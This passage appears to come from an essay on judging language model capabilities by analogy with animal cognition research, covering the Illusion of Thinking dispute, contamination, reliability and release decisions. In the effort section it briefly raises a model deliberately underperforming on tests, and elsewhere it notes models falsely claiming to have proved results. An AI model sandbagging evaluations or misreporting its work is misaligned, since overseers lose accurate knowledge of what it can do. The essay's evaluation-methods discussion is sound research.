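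Problems that are easy for people are not always easy for models. On Kelly and colleagues' initial set of problems, people did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76% correct) and best on vision (84%). On the smaller final set, models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Three of four people asked to list the capital letters in a sentence added or left out a letter. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) questions the assumption that researchers should evaluate models on benchmarks meant for humans, and the reversal in scores is a good reason to question it.

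The best model answered 97.8% of the problems correctly on a single try. Individual people averaged 90.8% on the problems they attempted from the final set, even though the researchers kept only problems that at least three of four people solved and looked for ones that models got wrong. So the errors don't show that the models are worse than people at these problems overall.

About 5% of the failures involved no wrong answer. Usually, a safety filter blocked the response or the model ran out of space before it reached an answer. Kelly and colleagues count both as failures, which is fair in a test of how reliable a product is. But if the question is what a model can do, a blocked response is more like a trial in which the experimenter never let the animal near the apparatus.

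### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by a team at Apple in June 2025, started a dispute in which running out of space was a central issue. The team tested reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, on four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

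Each model's accuracy fell almost to zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they were usually far from their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Critics objected that the models had to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves with 15 disks. At about ten tokens per move, the list would be roughly 330,000 tokens long, but the limit was 64,000. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which models had to write a short program to print the moves instead. Several models did this with very high accuracy for 15 disks, in under 5,000 tokens.

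Some of the River Crossing puzzles also had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out. Failing those puzzles is therefore not evidence about the model.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The failures on smaller puzzles remained. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, when the full list of moves would have fitted easily in their output. With eight disks, they typically made their first mistake after about 40 moves.

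The models might have failed because occasional slips add up over a long solution. Shojaee and colleagues checked part of this explanation by removing the randomness from how one model, DeepSeek-R1, chose its words. It did slightly worse, failing with eight disks, where it had previously solved 18.2% of the puzzles. A constant risk of a slip on each move also fits the other results poorly. If a model made its first mistake after about 40 moves on average, it should get through the 31 moves for five disks only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five. It also got past 100 moves with ten disks but made mistakes within the first 50 with 12, so longer puzzles seem to have made even the early moves less reliable.

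The River Crossing results are harder to interpret. Models mostly failed even the version with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. But Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data may have included few examples of this puzzle, so the models may have failed because they had little training on it.

The successful programs don't prove that the models found the method themselves, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common and a model could reproduce one from memory. A better test would ask for a program to solve a variation that nobody has published. If models could write that program but still couldn't list the moves for eight disks, their difficulty would be in carrying out the steps, not in finding the method.

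Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses a program to a student who uses software in an exam on integration by hand. That comparison is fair for a claim about carrying out steps unaided, but Millière and Rathkopf's comparison to a student who needs pen and paper is better for a claim about finding a solution. The evidence supports the narrow claim that these reasoning models couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure by writing down every step, even when they had the method.

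The suggestion that language models face fundamental barriers to reasoning now looks wrong. The field's recent advances, as listed by Kelly and colleagues in November 2026, include AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

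## Where language models differ from animals as test subjects

A crow gets tired, gets full and learns from every trial, but a language model can start each attempt from the same state, so a researcher can give it the same problem thousands of times at little cost. If a model can solve a certain kind of problem but succeeds only one time in 20, it would fail ten attempts in a row 60% of the time, but a hundred in a row only 0.6% of the time. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for a long run of failures.

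Repeated trials don't rule out a badly worded prompt, which may mislead the model every time. Kelly and colleagues wrote each of their problems in four versions, which differed in details such as names or layout, and gave each version to each model six times. When one of the 12 best models made errors on a problem, they were usually all on one version (61% to 85% of cases, depending on the model), and the model solved the other three every time. A researcher who had only that one version could have repeated it many times and still reached the wrong conclusion. Researchers can reword a prompt in minutes, but building a new apparatus for crows can take months.

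Researchers can also look at the probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), a study of memory and self-control in language models, recommends recording both the model's response and the probability it assigned to the right answer. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 40% but writes something else has nearly succeeded, while one that assigns it 0.001% has not. With an animal, researchers usually need many trials to detect a weak preference.

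Researchers can also rule out misunderstanding of the task more easily with a model than with an animal. In the n-back memory task, the subject sees a series of items and says whether each one matches the item a set number of places earlier. *CogBattery* (2026), which covers 54 models and 13 cognitive tasks, notes that models can fail n-back tasks because they misunderstand them. The bonobos that failed to learn the order of colours had an average of 2,370 trials, and they may still not have understood what the buttons were for. With a model, a researcher can put examples in the prompt or train the model briefly on the task's format. This training might teach the ability itself, so it is safer to train the model on easy items, such as matches one place back, and test it on matches three places back.

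If a model still appears to lack an ability after researchers have repeated the test many times, varied the prompts, checked the model's probabilities and trained it on the format, that is stronger evidence than most failures in animal research provide. Researchers outside the company that makes a model often can't do all of this, because they may not be able to see its probabilities or train it.

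None of these methods helps if the scoring is wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems in a widely used programming test, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct programs. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining 19%. Models whose correct programs were rejected were treated like the bumblebees that got no credit for reaching the flower by hanging from the ceiling.

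### Effort and refusals

Language models don't get hungry or bored. The nearest counterparts to motivation are refusals and effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Raising the effort from low to maximum increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy on Kelly and colleagues' problems from 79% to 92%, but Gemini 4 Neon scored 97% at both settings. The comparison with motivation is loose, because raising the effort also gives the model more computation, which is like giving a person more time.

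A model's effort and refusals are easier to deal with than an animal's motivation. Bitterman could not make a goldfish exactly as hungry as a rat, but an experimenter can set a model's effort to its maximum. A refusal is also visible, whereas a bored monkey may choose at random. Kelly and colleagues' problems were all harmless, but Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts, which anyone can exclude. If a model answers at full effort and still fails, the failure is stronger evidence of inability than one from an animal that may not have cared. But a model might underperform deliberately, and repeating the test could then produce the same misleading failure every time.

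### What Boesch's demand could mean for a model

Boesch wants researchers to test animals that were raised naturally, in the places where they live. Language models have no natural habitat, and every copy of a model has had the same training, so there is no wild population with abilities that the tested copies never developed. But a model's failure is still weaker evidence when the test leaves out the realistic tasks, tools or time that the model would have in normal use.

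A model's tools usually reach it through a *harness*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report changing their tests of mathematical ability to be more like real mathematical work. Since August 2026 they have run each model in its recommended harness, with software for calculation. They block internet access because the answers are in published papers. They found that the choice of harness made little difference to overall scores, but that prompts, limits on tools and connection failures can matter a great deal. When their results differ from those a company reports, they investigate before publishing.

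*CheeseBench* (2026) gives language models tests based on rodent experiments, with a numerical reward as the only feedback. This is a reasonable way to find out how well a model learns from reward alone, but it would be a poor way to find out what the model can do when someone explains the task, as people normally do.

Kelly and colleagues did not give the model tools because they wanted their results to reflect the model itself. This is a good way to measure the model's own abilities, but someone deciding whether to use or release a model needs to know what it can do with tools.

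### Remembered answers and shortcuts

A language model, unlike a crow, may well have been trained on the published research on string pulling. *Data contamination* happens when test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own GPT-5.2, had memorised some of the solutions to a test's programming problems. A model can pass such a test without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind, so its success is weaker evidence of that ability than it seems.

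Animals memorise answers too, but usually only those they learn during the experiment. *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025), which draws on animal research for principles for testing language models, describes a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees had to pick the item that matched a sample. They were right more than 90% of the time, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules for particular items rather than a general rule about matching. In a later experiment, pigeons memorised the answers when there were only 24 stimuli but switched to a general rule with larger sets of up to 768. Researchers can count the stimuli a pigeon has seen, but it is much harder to be sure what was in a language model's training data.

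A subject can also pass by using a cue that the experimenter overlooked. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, compare this to Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner. Their example from AI is image-recognition networks, some of which identify objects as accurately as people do but lose that accuracy when someone alters the images in ways people can't see. The networks had mostly been relying on superficial features such as texture.

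The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a more recent example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Her group asked three reasoning models to solve puzzles by working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and to state that rule. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other cases, their rule was wrong or fitted the examples by using something irrelevant, such as the numbers that stood for the colours. An unintended rule isn't necessarily a bad one, and rejecting it only because people wouldn't use it would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. Researchers can find out whether the rule is bad by testing the model on new puzzles where the intended and unintended rules give different answers.

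A model can also fail because a question looks familiar. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had either accepted a false premise or answered the well-known version of a puzzle, missing the detail that the researchers had changed. A model that missed the change might well have solved the new puzzle if it had never seen the original.

Test designers can do much to reduce contamination. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 problems private. Dekoninck and colleagues write new questions from recent papers, and models have nearly always done about equally well on question sets from before and after the models' release, so memorization probably adds little to those scores. Some of their questions require a formal proof, which a computer program checks. If a model proves something that nobody had proved before, the proof can't have been in its training data,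 so its success is very strong evidence of ability.

### Reliability

Megan the chimpanzee avoided the trap on 80 of 100 trials, which is enough to show that a chimpanzee can learn the task. People depend on language models in a way that nobody depends on Megan, so a model's *reliability*, meaning how consistently it succeeds at something it can do, can matter to them as much as the capacity itself.

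Kelly and colleagues measured reliability by estimating how often a model would get a problem right 16 times in a row, with four attempts at each of the problem's four versions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. All five could solve at least one version of every problem, so capacity was not the main obstacle. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92% on the stricter measure because it tended to fail the same few prompts repeatedly. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have scored only about 70%.

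Suppose a company uses a model to read 1,000 invoices, and it reads 97% correctly. Unless something flags the 30 it misread, an employee has to check all 1,000 to find them. The model can clearly read invoices, but it may not save the company much work.

These figures probably understate how reliable the models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models got wrong. Each person answered a given question only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would be more consistent than the models.

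### How long a verdict lasts

Findings about language models go out of date far more quickly than findings about animals. An experimenter who doubts a 1966 result about pigeons can repeat the test today, because pigeons are still much the same. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school competition with six problems that require full proofs. They gave the first models the problems within hours of their release, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Seven of the 11 models they eventually tested scored below 5%. They concluded that language models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning".

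This was a fair verdict on most of those models. Each had four attempts at every problem, experienced human judges graded the proofs, and the seven weakest models produced only one perfect solution in 168 attempts. But later models did better. The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 2 points out of 42, while a version released that May scored 12.6. By 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, had replaced their competition problems with questions from current research because models had improved so much. The best model's score on these questions rose from just under 20% to 80.6% within a year. Only some of the research questions require a proof, so the scores can't be compared directly with those from the olympiad, but it is no longer plausible that the best models are far from olympiad-level reasoning.

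Another finding from 2025 is out of date. Petrov and colleagues found that models almost always claimed to have solved the problems, even when their proofs were wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues now ask models to prove statements known to be false. On the August 2026 set, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved one.

A thousand attempts by one model, like a thousand trials with one crow, can establish a good deal about that subject but very little about others. A claim that language models can't do something should therefore say which models, versions and settings were tested. Repeating the test on the same model may even be impossible. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while developing their questions, but by the time they ran the final tests, requests for it went to its successor.

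Some limits should last longer because they follow from how a whole class of models works. For example, models struggle with multi-step problems when they must answer immediately. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that this limit applies to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so better training alone won't remove it.

### Which mistake costs more

A company deciding whether a model is safe to release can wrongly conclude that it lacks a capacity or that it has one. Which mistake is worse depends on the capacity. If the capacity is dangerous, such as the ability to break into computer systems, wrongly concluding that the model lacks it could lead the company to release the model without safeguards. The opposite mistake would lead to unnecessary safeguards or a delay, and people would lose the use of a model that would have been safe.

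Suppose the first mistake is 20 times as bad as the second, and that safeguards would prevent the harm. Safeguards are then worth having whenever the probability that the model has the capacity is above 5%. If the company starts with a probability of 50%, a failure on a test as good as the crow's test with positive controls would lower it to 8%, so safeguards would still be worth having. A failure would lower it to 5% only if the test detected the capacity in about 95% of the models that have it. To be that sensitive, the test should give the model at least as much help as a determined user could, including tools, many attempts and, where users could train the model themselves, training.

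For a protective capacity, such as recognising dangerous requests, the worse mistake is instead to conclude wrongly that the model has the capacity. People will then rely on a protection that isn't there, whereas if the company wrongly denies the capacity, they will only do some unnecessary checking.

Reliability also matters differently for language models than for animals. Someone who wants to misuse a model can try again after each failure. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 87%, so an average score of 2% is a poor reason to call the model harmless. A protective capacity, such as recognising dangerous requests, has to work nearly every time. A model that recognises 99% of these requests will still miss 10,000 in a million.
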